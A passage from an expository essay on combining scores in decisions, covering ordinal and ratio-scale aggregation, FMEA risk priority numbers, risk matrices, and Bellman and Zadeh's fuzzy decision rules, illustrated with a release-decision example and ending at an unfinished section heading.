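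Panels often use a few named levels instead of a continuous range. *Aggregation on Finite Ordinal Scales by Scale Independent Functions* (2004) connects the results for continuous scales to scales with finitely many levels, such as a five-level rating.

### Rules for separate ordinal scales

A shared scale is a strong assumption, because somebody has to match each level of acceptability with a level of benefit. The survey *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) therefore treats independent ordinal scales separately. On independent scales, anyone may relabel one column without changing the other, as the fourth-power example did.

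Marichal uses a result by Kim (1990) to show that a continuous rule passes the test on independent ordinal scales only if it uses only one column or gives every option the same result. In the release example, a rule that uses only acceptability picks C, and one that uses only benefit picks A. No rule that passes the test can pick B, although many people would want a compromise from combining the two columns.

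One way around this is to add ranks instead of grades, since relabelling never changes a rank. A ranks third for acceptability and first for benefit, B ranks second for both, and C ranks first and third, so all three tie with a total of 4. If we add a fourth option, D, with a grade of 0.5 in each column, A and C each fall to fourth place in one column and their totals rise to 5, while B stays at 4 and wins. D is worse than B on both counts, so nobody would choose it, but including it breaks the tie. Kim's result doesn't cover rank sums because it concerns rules that score each option from its own grades alone, and a rank also depends on the other options.

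If one option is at least as good as another in every column and better in at least one, it remains the better option however the scores are renumbered, provided their order is kept. Eliminating the worse options this way is often a useful first step with a long list, but it eliminates none here because A, B and C rank in opposite orders for acceptability and benefit.

### Why ratio scales favour the geometric mean

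Scores on ratio scales carry more information, so more rules for combining them give an order that doesn't depend on the units. In the important case, each score has a true zero but its own unit, like weight and height. Adding people's weights to their heights gives totals whose order can change when the weights are converted from kilograms to pounds. Multiplying avoids this, because the conversion increases everyone's product by the same factor of about 2.2 and the order stays the same.

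Roberts illustrates this with test results for three computer systems, R, M and Z, from Fleming and Wallace (1986). Each system was scored on five benchmarks. To make the benchmarks comparable, an analyst divides every score by one reference system's score on the same benchmark, then averages each system's five results. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of those five results.

| System | Arithmetic mean, relative to R | Arithmetic mean, relative to M | Geometric mean, relative to R | Geometric mean, relative to M |
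|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| M | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Z | 1.07 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

If higher is better, the ordinary average ranks Z first when R is the reference, but ranks R first when M is the reference. An analyst could therefore change the winner by changing the reference. The geometric mean ranks R first, M second and Z third with either reference.

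In 1964, the psychologist Duncan Luce proved a theorem about this. Suppose the scores *a*₁ to *aₙ* are positive numbers on ratio scales with independent units, the combined score is also on a ratio scale, and the rule is continuous. Then the rule must have the form

*F* = *k* × *a*₁^*c*₁ × *a*₂^*c*₂ × … × *aₙ*^*cₙ*

where *k* is a positive constant and the exponents *c* are fixed numbers. János Aczél and Roberts added two conditions in *On the possible merging functions* (1989): equal scores must combine to that same score, and swapping the inputs must make no difference. Only the geometric mean meets them all. It isn't even necessary to assume that the combined score is on a ratio scale. *Determining merged relative scores* requires only that comparisons survive separate changes of unit, and the rule must then be an increasing or decreasing function of a product of powers.

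The condition about swapping inputs makes all the exponents equal. Without it, each exponent acts as a weight. In the release example, B has the highest product if the exponent on benefit is between about 0.2 and 3.1 times the exponent on acceptability. Above 3.1, A has the highest product, so squaring the benefit grades leaves B in front, but raising them to the fourth power puts A in front. If the grades were on ratio scales, raising them to a power would not be a mere relabelling, but the panel would still have to decide how much each column should count.

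The arithmetic mean has a similar justification for interval scales. Aczél, Roberts and Rosenbaum showed that if the scores have a common unit but separate zeros, and the combined score is also on an interval scale, the rule must be a weighted sum plus a constant. If the same two conditions are added, the rule must be the arithmetic mean.

Even on an interval scale, totals with different numbers of terms can't be reliably compared. Roberts compares a direct route of length 15 with a detour made of two legs, 2 and 4, which total 6. If the numbers were only on an interval scale, an analyst could triple each one and add 100. The direct route would then score 145 and the detour 218, so the longer route would become the shorter one. The ranking can reverse in the same way when a safety team compares total interval scores for a system with three hazards and one with eight.

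### The risk priority number

Many engineers routinely multiply ordinal ratings. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 on severity, frequency and how likely later tests are to miss it. Multiplying the three ratings gives the *risk priority number*, from 1 to 1,000, and the team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first. In *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005), John Bowles described the method as well documented and easy to apply but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

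Reversing the direction of the rating scales can change which failure comes first. In an invented example, failure X is rated 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, so its risk priority number, the product of the three ratings, is 54. Failure Y is rated 4 on all three, so its number is 64 and it comes first. If the team had instead numbered its levels from 1 for the worst to 10 for the mildest, and dealt with the lowest products first, X's ratings would be 2, 9 and 8, with a product of 144. Y's would be 7, 7 and 7, with a product of 343. X would then come first, although the team's opinion of both failures is the same.

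Reversing the numbers keeps the steps between levels equal, so the ranking would be unreliable even if the ratings were on interval scales. Multiplication needs a true zero, which the ratings don't have. For the product to be meaningful, a severity of 8 would have to be twice as bad as a severity of 4, and an occurrence rating of 8 would have to mean twice as many failures as a rating of 4. If each step up in occurrence stood for ten times as many failures, going from 4 to 8 would mean 10,000 times as many, but the risk priority number would only double.

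Multiplying can also give very different failures the same score. A catastrophic failure that almost never occurs (rated 10, 1 and 4) scores 40, and so does a trivial one that occurs constantly (1, 10 and 4). The 1,000 possible sets of ratings produce only 120 different products.

Teams can set priorities without multiplying scores. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, proposed a method that uses qualitative ratings directly, without converting them into arbitrary numbers. Some teams instead use "action priority" tables, which *Examining Risk Priority Numbers in FMEA*, a guide from the engineering company HBK, lists alongside the risk priority number. They look up the combination of ratings in the table to find its priority. Changing the numbers used to label the levels doesn't affect the priorities, because the table depends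 on each level's written description. But someone still has to decide which combinations deserve high priority, which means deciding how to trade off severity against frequency.

### Risk matrices

A *risk matrix* is a similar table with only two inputs. Its rows are levels of likelihood, its columns are levels of severity, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Nelson (2019), in *Fuzzy Inference Systems for Risk Appraisal in Military Operational Planning*, found risk matrices almost everywhere in American military planning and judged them "demonstrably problematic at best". He attributed the problems to people misunderstanding and misapplying what the matrices imply about quantities.

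One such problem appears when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones tend to be rare, a pattern that the risk analyst Tony Cox warned about in 2008. Suppose a simple matrix splits likelihood and severity at 0.5, where severity is a share of the worst possible loss. A hazard above 0.5 on both counts is high risk, a hazard above it on one count is medium, and any other hazard is low. Here are two hazards:

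| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |

Q's expected loss is four times P's, but P has the higher rating in the matrix. For both hazards, likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. If every hazard on a team's list has this total, every medium hazard has a smaller expected loss than every low one. A medium hazard has one number above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so their product is below 0.125. A low hazard has both numbers between 0.25 and 0.5, so their product is at least 0.125. When comparing a medium hazard with a low one, the team would therefore do better to choose at random than to use the matrix.

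This is an extreme case. If likelihood and severity were always equal, every hazard the same matrix rated high would have a larger expected loss than every hazard it rated low. How far a matrix misleads therefore depends on which hazards a team rates, as well as on where the team draws the lines between ratings. A team that has the actual probabilities and losses can multiply them to compare expected losses without the matrix. That comparison is meaningful because both scales have a true zero.

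### The case for using them anyway

Defenders of both tools usually say they are for screening and discussion, not measurement. An FMEA can have hundreds of entries, and no team could estimate a probability and a loss for each. HBK describes FMEA as a collaborative method in which people from different functions try to anticipate failures. On this view, much of the benefit comes from getting a designer and a test engineer to explain why one rated a failure 3 and the other 8, and the multiplied scores only set the order of discussion.

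This defence is reasonable within limits. If one failure has ratings at least as bad as another's on all three counts, no increasing relabelling can put it lower, so ranking by risk priority number is never wrong for these pairs. But if a team sets a cutoff at, say, 60 and never discusses anything below it, X would get no attention despite its severity of 9, because of an arbitrary choice of numbers. A team can guard against this by reviewing every very severe failure regardless of its product, or by trying different numbers and checking which entries cross the cutoff.

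Statisticians have a similar argument about averaging survey answers. *Measured Inference* contrasts "measurement bureaucrats", who follow Stevens and allow certain statistical tests only for interval or ratio data, with "statistical libertarians", who think measurement theory places essentially no limits on statistics. In practice, researchers tend to side with the libertarians. In *Meaningless but useful information*, Marchant reports that all his colleagues in a psychology department routinely add and average ordinal scores. He also quotes a textbook that recommends rating scales because researchers can treat the results as interval measurements.

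Disagreement about averaging these scores is often about whether the steps between them are close enough to equal. If they are, any plausible renumbering will change the scores only slightly, and a large difference between two averages will remain. That can be good enough for a job satisfaction survey, but it is less reassuring for a release decision in which a grade of 0.2 might mean "slightly worrying" to one panellist and "intolerable" to another.

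### Can different kinds of factor be added at all?

The writer Elliot Temple objects to weighted scores more generally, arguing that people can't add factors from different dimensions, such as a pet's price and its cuteness, any more than they can add grams to hours. A weighted sum avoids this problem only by converting every factor into points of "goodness". But converting both cuteness and friendliness into goodness also determines how much cuteness is worth a given amount of friendliness, so Temple says the points don't help someone who can't make that comparison directly. He suspects that people adjust the weights until the totals match what they already believed, as when a college ranking has to put Harvard near the top.

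He allows exceptions in narrow settings such as chess, where programs count a rook as about five pawns. This works well because the game has fixed rules and one clear goal. For most other decisions, he recommends asking whether each factor is good enough, scoring it 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and multiplying the scores, so that one failure rules an option out. If the panel set the pass mark at 0.5 for both columns, only B would pass. The result would stay the same if the panel relabelled the grades, provided it relabelled the pass marks too.

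Temple is right that two columns can't be added just because both range from 0 to 1. Roberts uses air pollution to show that even a sum of quantities in the same physical unit can be a poor measure of harm. In the early 1970s, analysts added up the mass of all pollutants and concluded that carbon monoxide made up more than half of the total. The sum was meaningful, since every term was a mass, but a gram of carbon monoxide does far less harm than a gram of nitrogen oxides. American standards allowed 7,800 units of carbon monoxide and only 330 of nitrogen oxides. When analysts divided each pollutant by its tolerated level before adding, carbon monoxide's share fell to just over 2%. The new index was also questionable, because it treated one pollutant at its full harmful level as no worse than five pollutants at 20% of theirs.

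The main reply to Temple is that people's choices can supply the missing conversion. Health economists ask how many years in perfect health someone would accept in place of ten years with moderate pain. If the answer is eight, a year with moderate pain counts as 0.8 of a healthy year, and economists can add the two kinds of year. A standard gamble does the same with probabilities, and the panel could use one to express the loss from a serious incident in units of benefit. The conversion only has to describe what this panel would give up in this decision, so it need not hold for other people or situations.

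Temple replies that these methods assume people already know how to compare the factors, and don't explain how to work it out. That is true, and it is a good reason to distrust a quick answer to an unfamiliar question. But setting his pass marks requires the same knowledge. Raising the pass mark for benefit from 0.5 to 0.7 would rule out B, the only acceptable option, so the panel has to decide whether the extra benefit is worth that loss. Pass marks also discard a lot of information, since an option that barely passes everything beats one that is superb in most respects and just misses a single mark.

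The panel can even make trade-offs without giving the grades any arithmetic meaning. Suppose the panel says it would prefer A to B if B's benefit fell below 0.4. B's benefit is 0.6, so the panel prefers B. Suppose it also says that C would need a benefit of 0.3 to be as good as B. C's benefit is only 0.1, so the panel prefers B to C as well. Both comparisons use only the order of the benefit grades, so relabelling the grades cannot change the result as long as their order stays the same.

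## How does fuzzy logic combine goals, constraints and probabilities?

Trade-offs like these require the panel to say how much of one thing it would give up for another. The panel can use the minimum rule, which picks the option whose lowest grade is highest, without making that comparison. Bellman and Zadeh proposed this rule for fuzzy decisions and extended it to actions with uncertain results. The extension matters for safety decisions because it combines a probability and a grade in one formula.

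### Goals and constraints as fuzzy sets

In ordinary optimisation, a constraint rules out some options, such as pumps that cost more than €5,000, and a goal ranks the rest. Bellman and Zadeh instead treat both as fuzzy sets over the same options, so an option can meet a goal or a constraint to any degree from 0 to 1. One of their fuzzy goals is that *x* "should be in the vicinity of" some fixed number. Luhandjula (1989), in *Fuzzy Optimization*, calls such methods symmetrical because goals and constraints enter the formula in the same way.

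A good decision should satisfy the goal *and* the constraint, so Bellman and Zadeh define the fuzzy decision as the intersection of the two sets. If *G*(*x*) is option *x*'s grade for the goal and *C*(*x*) its grade for the constraint, its grade as a decision is

*D*(*x*) = min(*G*(*x*), *C*(*x*))

With more goals and constraints, *D*(*x*) is the lowest of all the grades. The best option is the one with the highest *D*(*x*). In one of Bellman and Zadeh's examples, option 5 is the best of ten, with a *D*(*x*) of 0.8. It therefore has a grade of at least 0.8 on every goal and constraint, while each of the other nine falls below 0.8 on at least one.

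Suppose a factory uses the rule to decide how many hours a week to spend inspecting a machine, where any number of hours, whole or fractional, is possible. Its goal is to catch most faults, and *x* hours of inspection meet this goal to the degree *x*/40, up to a grade of 1 at 40 hours. Its constraint is that inspection should not take much more than 10 hours. The constraint grade is 1 up to 10 hours and then falls evenly, reaching 0 at 20 hours. Under the rule, the factory chooses 16 hours, where both grades are 0.4, because any other number of hours would lower one of the two grades.

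When the grades follow straight lines like these, a computer can find the answer by looking for the largest number that no grade falls below. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves easily. Luhandjula credits Hans-Jürgen Zimmermann with this approach and lists applications to diets, maintenance schedules and inventory planning. He also thinks decision-makers may want to know about options close to the best one. In the factory, 15 hours has a grade of 0.375 and 17 hours a grade of 0.3, so an hour too many is worse than an hour too few.

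### Hard and soft versions of "and"

Bellman and Zadeh describe the minimum as a "hard" version of "and", because a high grade on one requirement can't make up for a low grade on another. At 10 hours, the factory meets its time constraint perfectly, but the option's overall grade is only 0.25, its grade for catching faults.

Their "soft" version multiplies the grades, which does allow trade-offs. The product is highest at 10 hours, where it is 0.25, compared with 0.16 at 16 hours. They also consider a weighted combination of the grades, with weights that add up to 1. Equal weights also give 10 hours. But if the weight on catching faults rises above about 0.57, the result jumps to 40 hours, where the time constraint has a grade of 0 and so adds nothing to the score.

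The same two sets of grades can therefore lead to 10, 16 or 40 hours of inspection, depending on the rule. All three rules are possible readings of "catch most faults and don't take much more than 10 hours", so someone has to decide which one the factory means.

Luhandjula also describes asymmetrical methods, which treat goals and constraints separately. The decision-maker sets a minimum grade for each constraint, then picks the option that best meets the goal among those that pass. The factory should inspect for 15 hours if it requires a grade of at least 0.5 for the time constraint, or for 12 hours if it requires at least 0.8. The factory still has to choose the minimum grade, but the choice is explicit.

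### The probability of a fuzzy event

In the factory, the grades depend only on the number of hours. But people often don't know what an action will lead to, and then they need a way to combine membership grades with probabilities. Zadeh had provided one in 1968, when he defined the probability of a fuzzy event as its expected membership grade. If outcome *x*₁ has probability *p*₁ and belongs to the fuzzy event *F* to the degree *μ*(*x*₁), and so on for the other outcomes, then

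*P*(*F*) = *p*₁*μ*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*μ*(*x*₂) + … + *pₙμ*(*xₙ*)

Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be 15 °C with probability 0.2, 20 °C with probability 0.5 and 25 °C with probability 0.3. If these temperatures have membership grades of 0, 0.6 and 1 in "warm", the probability of a warm day is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6. If every grade is 0 or 1, the formula gives an ordinary probability. For example, if only 25 °C counts as warm, the probability of a warm day is 0.3.

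The formula is the expected utility formula with membership grades in place of utilities, but these grades, like the panel's, need not be utilities. For example, a day certain to be 20 °C gets 0.6, as does a day with a 60% chance of 25 °C and a 40% chance of 15 °C, but a couple planning an outdoor wedding may strongly prefer the first.

### A probability meets a grade

Bellman and Zadeh applied this definition to an example system with three states. An operator chooses one of two inputs, and the system moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the input and the current state. The operator makes this choice twice, and the system moves after each one. Ending in state 1, 2 or 3 meets the fuzzy goal to degree 0.3, 1 or 0.8, respectively. A fuzzy constraint gives inputs 1 and 2 grades of 0.7 and 1 at the first step, and 1 and 0.6 at the second.

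Iwamoto, Tsurusaki and Fujita, in *Conditional Decision-Making in Fuzzy Environment*, later reworked the example in full. These are the figures for the second step:

| Current state | Input | Chances of ending in states 1, 2, 3 | Expected goal grade | Constraint grade | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.93 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
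| 2 | 1 | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.1, 0, 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

In state 1, input 1 has an expected goal grade of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.42. Its constraint grade is 1, so its score is 0.42. Input 2 has an expected goal grade of 0.93, but its constraint grade limits its score to 0.6. The operator should choose input 2.

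Suppose the constraint gave input 2 a grade of 0.4 instead of 0.6. Its score would fall to 0.4 and input 1 would score higher, even though the probabilities are unchanged. The operator would then get an expected goal grade of 0.42 instead of 0.93 because of a small change in how well input 2 fits a vague requirement.

Changes in the probabilities, however, may not affect the score. With the original grades, input 2's score stays at 0.6 as long as its expected goal grade is at least 0.6. Its chance of ending in state 1, the worst state, could rise from 10% to 57% without changing the score.

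Both effects occur because the rule compares an average over uncertain outcomes (0.93) with a rating of how well an input meets a requirement (0.6), as if both were on the same scale.

### Small probabilities and normalisation

Bellman and Zadeh warned that if the probability of meeting the goal is small for every option, it is always the lower number in this comparison, so the constraints have no influence on the choice. Their remedy is to normalise the goal, which means rescaling its grades so that the highest is 1.

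Suppose a rescue team is looking for a lost hiker and can search only one place today. The team first compares the cliff, the river and the forest, and later considers a night flight. The figures are invented, and the safety column grades how safe each search would be for the rescuers.

| Search | Chance of finding the hiker | Safety | Lower number, raw | Lower number, chances divided by 0.03 | Lower number, chances divided by 0.10 |
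|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| River | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Forest | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Night flight | 0.10 | 0.05 | – | – | 0.05 |

With the raw numbers, the team should search the cliff as long as its safety grade is above 0.02, however far above. If the team first divides all three chances by the highest, 0.03, safety affects the choice and the team should search the river instead.

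But the rescaled chances are no longer probabilities. They show how each search compares with the most promising one, so they change when the list changes. When the team adds the night flight, the highest chance becomes 0.10 and the cliff ranks first again. The night flight ranks last, yet adding it changes the choice between two other options.

Multiplying avoids this problem because normalising the chances, like changing a unit, doesn't change the order of the products. The river ranks first with a product of 0.012, followed by the cliff and the forest at 0.009 each and the night flight at 0.005.

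### When the probability is a risk

In safety decisions, the numbers often have the opposite pattern. The probability of avoiding an incident is usually close to 1, so it is rarely the lower number. In the release example, if *p* is an option's yearly probability of a serious incident, min(1 − *p*, benefit) gives

- A (open release): min(0.98, 0.9) = 0.9
- B (vetted users): min(0.996, 0.6) = 0.6
- C (withheld): min(0.9995, 0.1) = 0.1

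Every score equals the benefit grade, so the risk has no effect and A ranks first. A's yearly probability of a serious incident could rise from 2% to 10% without lowering its score, and A would remain first until that probability passed 40%.

Bellman and Zadeh's remedy of dividing the three probabilities by the highest of them, 0.9995, doesn't help here because they are all close to 1 already and barely change. The soft "and", which multiplies (1 − *p*) by the benefit, isn't much better. It gives about 0.88 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.10 for C, and A would stay first until its probability of an incident reached about 34%. Multiplying assumes that an incident cancels the option's benefit but does no further harm. This is the same as setting the loss *L* in the expected-value formula equal to the benefit, which is at most 0.9 here, far below the 18.75 at which B overtakes A.

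The minimum rule reflects the risk only if someone first converts its probability into a grade for how acceptable it is. With the panel's acceptability grades, the rule picks B, but that result depends on how the panel converted the probability. If the panel had given a 2% yearly risk a grade of 0.65 instead of 0.2, A's lowest grade would have been 0.65 and the rule would have picked A.

### Averages of minimums and minimums of averages

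Bellman and Zadeh solved their two-step example backwards, using dynamic programming. They first found the best score for each state at the second step, which is 0.6, 0.82 and 0.6 for states 1, 2 and 3. They then used those scores in place of the goal grades to choose the first input. From state 1, input 2 leads back to state 1 with probability 0.1 and to state 2 with probability 0.9, so the expected score is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.798. The constraint grade of 1 leaves this score unchanged, and it is higher than the 0.622 for input 1.

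In *Stochastic Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment*, Iwamoto and Fujita (1995) agreed with Bellman and Zadeh's results for systems that move predictably but got different results for systems that move at random, for which they proposed another backward method. Iwamoto and colleagues explain the disagreement by listing every path the system can take. For each path, they find the lowest of three grades, one for each of the two inputs and one for the final state. They then average these minimums by probability and look for the plan with the highest average. Bellman and Zadeh's method doesn't always find this plan, because it averages the later grades before taking the minimum.

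The difference already appears in the last step from state 1. If the operator chooses input 2, the goal grade has a 10% chance of being 0.3 and a 90% chance of being 1. The constraint grade is 0.6 either way, so the lower grade is 0.3 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, for an average of 0.57. Bellman and Zadeh's formula gives 0.6 because it lets the chance of a very good final state make up for the chance of a bad one, even though the constraint caps the grade for the good one at 0.6.

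| Starting state | Bellman and Zadeh's method | Highest expected minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.622 | 0.583 |

The effect on the operator's choices is slight in this example. From state 2, Bellman and Zadeh's method treats the two first inputs as equally good, while their expected minimums are 0.583 for input 1 and 0.595 for input 2. Otherwise, the best inputs are the same. (Iwamoto and colleagues also correct a simpler error in the published solution, which gave input 1 as the best first choice from state 1.)

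The gap can be much larger. Suppose an engineer is choosing between two repairs, each with a constraint grade of 0.5. The first is certain to meet the goal to degree 0.45. The second is equally likely to meet it fully or not at all, so its expected goal grade is 0.5. Bellman and Zadeh's method scores the repairs 0.45 and 0.5, which favors the second. The expected minimums are 0.45 and 0.25, because the second repair gets 0.5 if it works and 0 if it fails. For a safety decision, the expected minimum seems much more sensible, since the second repair has a 50% chance of failing completely.

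Iwamoto and colleagues show that Bellman and Zadeh's method correctly solves a different problem, in which the decision-maker treats everything after the current step as a lottery with a single average value. The two problems have the same answer if the rule adds or multiplies the grades, because averaging first or last then makes no difference. The answers can differ if the rule takes the minimum grade.

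Maximising the expected minimum also makes planning harder. Ueno and Iwamoto point out in *Optimization of threshold memberships over fuzzy decision process* that when a rule adds up scores, there is always a best plan that depends only on the current state. With a minimum, earlier grades can matter too. Suppose the last step offers a choice between a certain grade of 0.5 and a gamble with equal chances of 1 and 0.3. If all the earlier grades were 1, the gamble is better, with an average of 0.65. But if an earlier grade was 0.5, the overall minimum can't exceed 0.5, so the gamble averages only 0.4 and the certain grade is better. Iwamoto and colleagues handle this by treating the lowest grade so far as part of the state.

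### Allowing some compensation

Many people find the minimum too strict because it depends only on an option's worst grade. Luhandjula wrote of its "ultra conservative character" and recommended compensatory rules, which let a gain on one grade make up for a loss on another. He considered all the usual versions of "and" in fuzzy logic too conservative. Even the product is conservative in one respect, since it never scores an option above its lowest grade.

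Zimmermann also studied how people combine grades in practice, in experiments with Ulrich Thole and Peter Zysno (1979) and again with Zysno (1980). The later work proposed a compensatory rule that lies between "and" and "or". For two grades *a* and *b*, it is

(*ab*)^(1 − *c*) × (1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))^*c*

where *c* is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the amount of compensation. When *c* is 0, the rule is the product. When *c* is 1, it is a soft version of "or", under which one high grade is enough. With *c* at 0.5 and the panel's grades for acceptability and benefit, A scores about 0.41, B 0.61 and C 0.32.

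Someone still has to choose *c*. Fitting it to people's judgements would make the formula better describe how they combine grades, but wouldn't show that they combine them well. In the release example the exact value hardly matters, because B comes first for any *c* below about 0.92. The choice of inputs matters far more. If an analyst replaces the acceptability grades with the probabilities of avoiding an incident, A comes first for almost every *c*.

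## What does a compatibility function measure?

The choice of inputs matters because a membership grade can mean several things, and only some of them belong in a formula with a probability. Zadeh (1978), in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility*, interpreted the grade as the *compatibility* of a value with a label, meaning how well the value fits the word. A *compatibility function* gives this grade for every value the word could describe. His function for "young" is 1 up to age 20, falls smoothly through 0.5 at 30, and reaches 0 at 40. Age 28 gets about 0.7.

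The release panel could draw a similar function for "low risk", where the value is a system's yearly probability of a serious incident. This invented function matches the panel's acceptability grades for its three options, whose risks are 0.0005, 0.004 and 0.02.

| Yearly risk | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with "low risk" | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

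Only the top row contains probabilities. The 0.7 for a risk of 0.004 describes how people use the words "low risk", and it would change with the kind of harm. A yearly chance of 0.004 is low for a power cut but high for a dam collapse.

The simplest way to get such a function is to ask an expert for it. In *Fuzzy Logic Beyond Traditional "And"-Operations*, Kreinovich and Kosheleva describe an expert who rates how well each value fits "small" on a scale from 0 to 1. They want the numbers so that machines can use experts' rules. A driver might say to brake "a little bit" when the car 100 metres ahead slows from 100 to 95 km/h, but an automatic system needs a specific braking force and duration.

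Another way is to ask many people a yes-or-no question and use the share who say yes. The two methods can give different grades. If all twenty members of a panel think 0.004 is fairly low, each might grade it 0.7. But all twenty might also say yes when asked whether it is low, which would make the grade 1.

### Similarity, preference and uncertainty

In *New Trends and Open Problems in Fuzzy Logic and Approximate Reasoning* (1996), Dubois and Prade distinguish three things a grade can express: similarity, preference and uncertainty. *The three semantics of fuzzy sets* (1997) covers the same distinction. The grade of 0.7 for a risk of 0.004 could express any of the three.

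If a compatibility function is read as a similarity, it measures how close a risk of 0.004 is to clear cases of low risk. An analyst who is unsure of the true risk can average the grades, weighted by probability, provided that equal differences in grade represent equal differences in closeness. The result is an average closeness, not the probability of any event. Taking the lower of a closeness and a probability makes no sense until someone decides which closeness matches which probability.

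If the compatibility function measures preference, the 0.7 is a value score for how satisfied the panel would be with a risk of 0.004. Multiplying such scores by probabilities ranks gambles correctly only if the scores are utilities. Comparing a score with a probability requires *commensurability*, the assumption that levels on the two scales can be matched. A standard gamble provides this match for utilities.

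The uncertainty reading applies when someone has heard only that "the risk is low". The 0.7 is then the degree to which a risk of 0.004 is possible, given that remark. Zadeh explicitly postulated that when we are told "John is young", the compatibility of 28 with "young" becomes the possibility that John is 28. If the listener later learns that the risk is exactly 0.004, the possibility of 0.004 rises to 1, but its fit with "low risk" is still 0.7.

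Under this reading, the 0.7 and the probability that the risk is 0.004 both describe the same ignorance, so the listener shouldn't multiply them and treat the result as a value. Dubois and Prade (2021), in *Making sense of fuzzy sets*, call fuzzy sets "epistemic" when they represent incomplete knowledge and "ontic" when they describe a thing itself. They warn that confusing the two leads to mistakes about tools as basic as distance and variance.

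### Possible and probable

A *possibility measure* grades uncertainty differently from probability. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two possibilities, not their sum. Zadeh illustrated the difference with the number of eggs a man called Hans eats for breakfast. The possibility of a number is how easily Hans could eat that many, and the probability is how likely he is to do so.

| Eggs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
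|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hans can easily eat three eggs but usually doesn't want to, so eating three has a possibility of 1 and a probability of only 0.1. A high possibility therefore doesn't imply a high probability. The only firm link between the two is that an impossible event must also be improbable. Similarly, a serious incident under open release may be fully possible, because nothing prevents it, even though its yearly probability is 0.02.

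Zadeh turned this link into his *possibility–probability consistency principle*. If the possibilities are π₁ to *π*ₙ and the probabilities are *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the degree of consistency between them is

*π*₁*p*₁ + *π*₂*p*₂ + … + *πₙpₙ*

For Hans this is 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1, the highest possible value. It would also be 1 if he were certain to eat four eggs every morning, so the possibilities don't determine the probabilities. If he were certain to eat eight, it would be 0.2. The formula is the same as for an expected membership grade, but here it measures how well two descriptions of Hans fit together, not how good a breakfast is. Zadeh called the principle an approximate version of a rule of thumb, not a precise law.

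Possibilities also make poor weights for averaging utilities. In *Towards Decision Making under General Uncertainty*, Pownuk, Kosheleva and Kreinovich assumed, among other things, that payments in two instalments are worth the sum of their values, and that merging two alternatives with the same outcome changes nothing. Their assumptions imply that an option's value is a weighted average of its utilities, and that the weight of a merged alternative is the sum of the two original weights. With probabilities, this gives expected utility.

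It gives nothing usable with Zadeh's possibilities. Two alternatives that each have a possibility of 0.6 also have a possibility of 0.6 when merged, so the weight for 0.6 would have to equal twice itself and must be zero. The same argument applies to every other grade. Pownuk and colleagues avoid this by replacing the rule of taking the larger possibility with a nearly identical rule that allows nonzero weights. They also work out the weights for another rule, *a* + *b* − *ab*, which gives a possibility of 0.5 a weight of 0.69 and a possibility of 0.9 a weight of 2.30. But a possibility of 1 gets an infinite weight, so that formula fails in the Hans example, where four of the possibilities are 1.

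### The chance that someone would use the word

Grades and probabilities combine without trouble if the grade is a probability too. On the likelihood reading, a grade of 0.7 is the chance that a competent speaker, told that the yearly risk is 0.004, would call the risk low. Woodall and Davis suggested this reading for the label on the desert bottle.

Suppose the analysts think option B's true risk is 0.002 with probability 0.6, 0.01 with probability 0.3 and 0.02 with probability 0.1. The average grade is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is now the probability that a speaker who learned the true risk would call it low.

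Analysts can also use the function to work out how much to learn from the word "low". If a well-informed colleague says that the risk is low but gives no figure, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the risk is 0.002 from 0.6 to 0.54/0.68, or about 0.79, and lowers the probability that it is 0.02 from 0.1 to about 0.03. This works only if the colleague's choice of words depends on the risk alone. A colleague who gets a bonus for an early release may say "low" much more readily, and the analysts would need a different function for that person.

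When grades are probabilities, the usual fuzzy rule for "and", which takes the minimum of the two grades, is no longer generally valid. If 70% of speakers would call B's risk low and 60% would call its benefit high, the share who would say both could be anything from 30% to 60%. The minimum rule gives 60%, which is right only if everyone who calls the benefit high also calls the risk low. The rule also gives 30% for "low and not low", though no consistent speaker would say both.

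This reading also covers only how people use the word "low", while the panel has to decide whether to accept the risk. A 68% chance that somebody would call a risk low doesn't determine that decision, because people can agree on the word and still disagree about how much a serious incident matters.

### The chance of meeting a target

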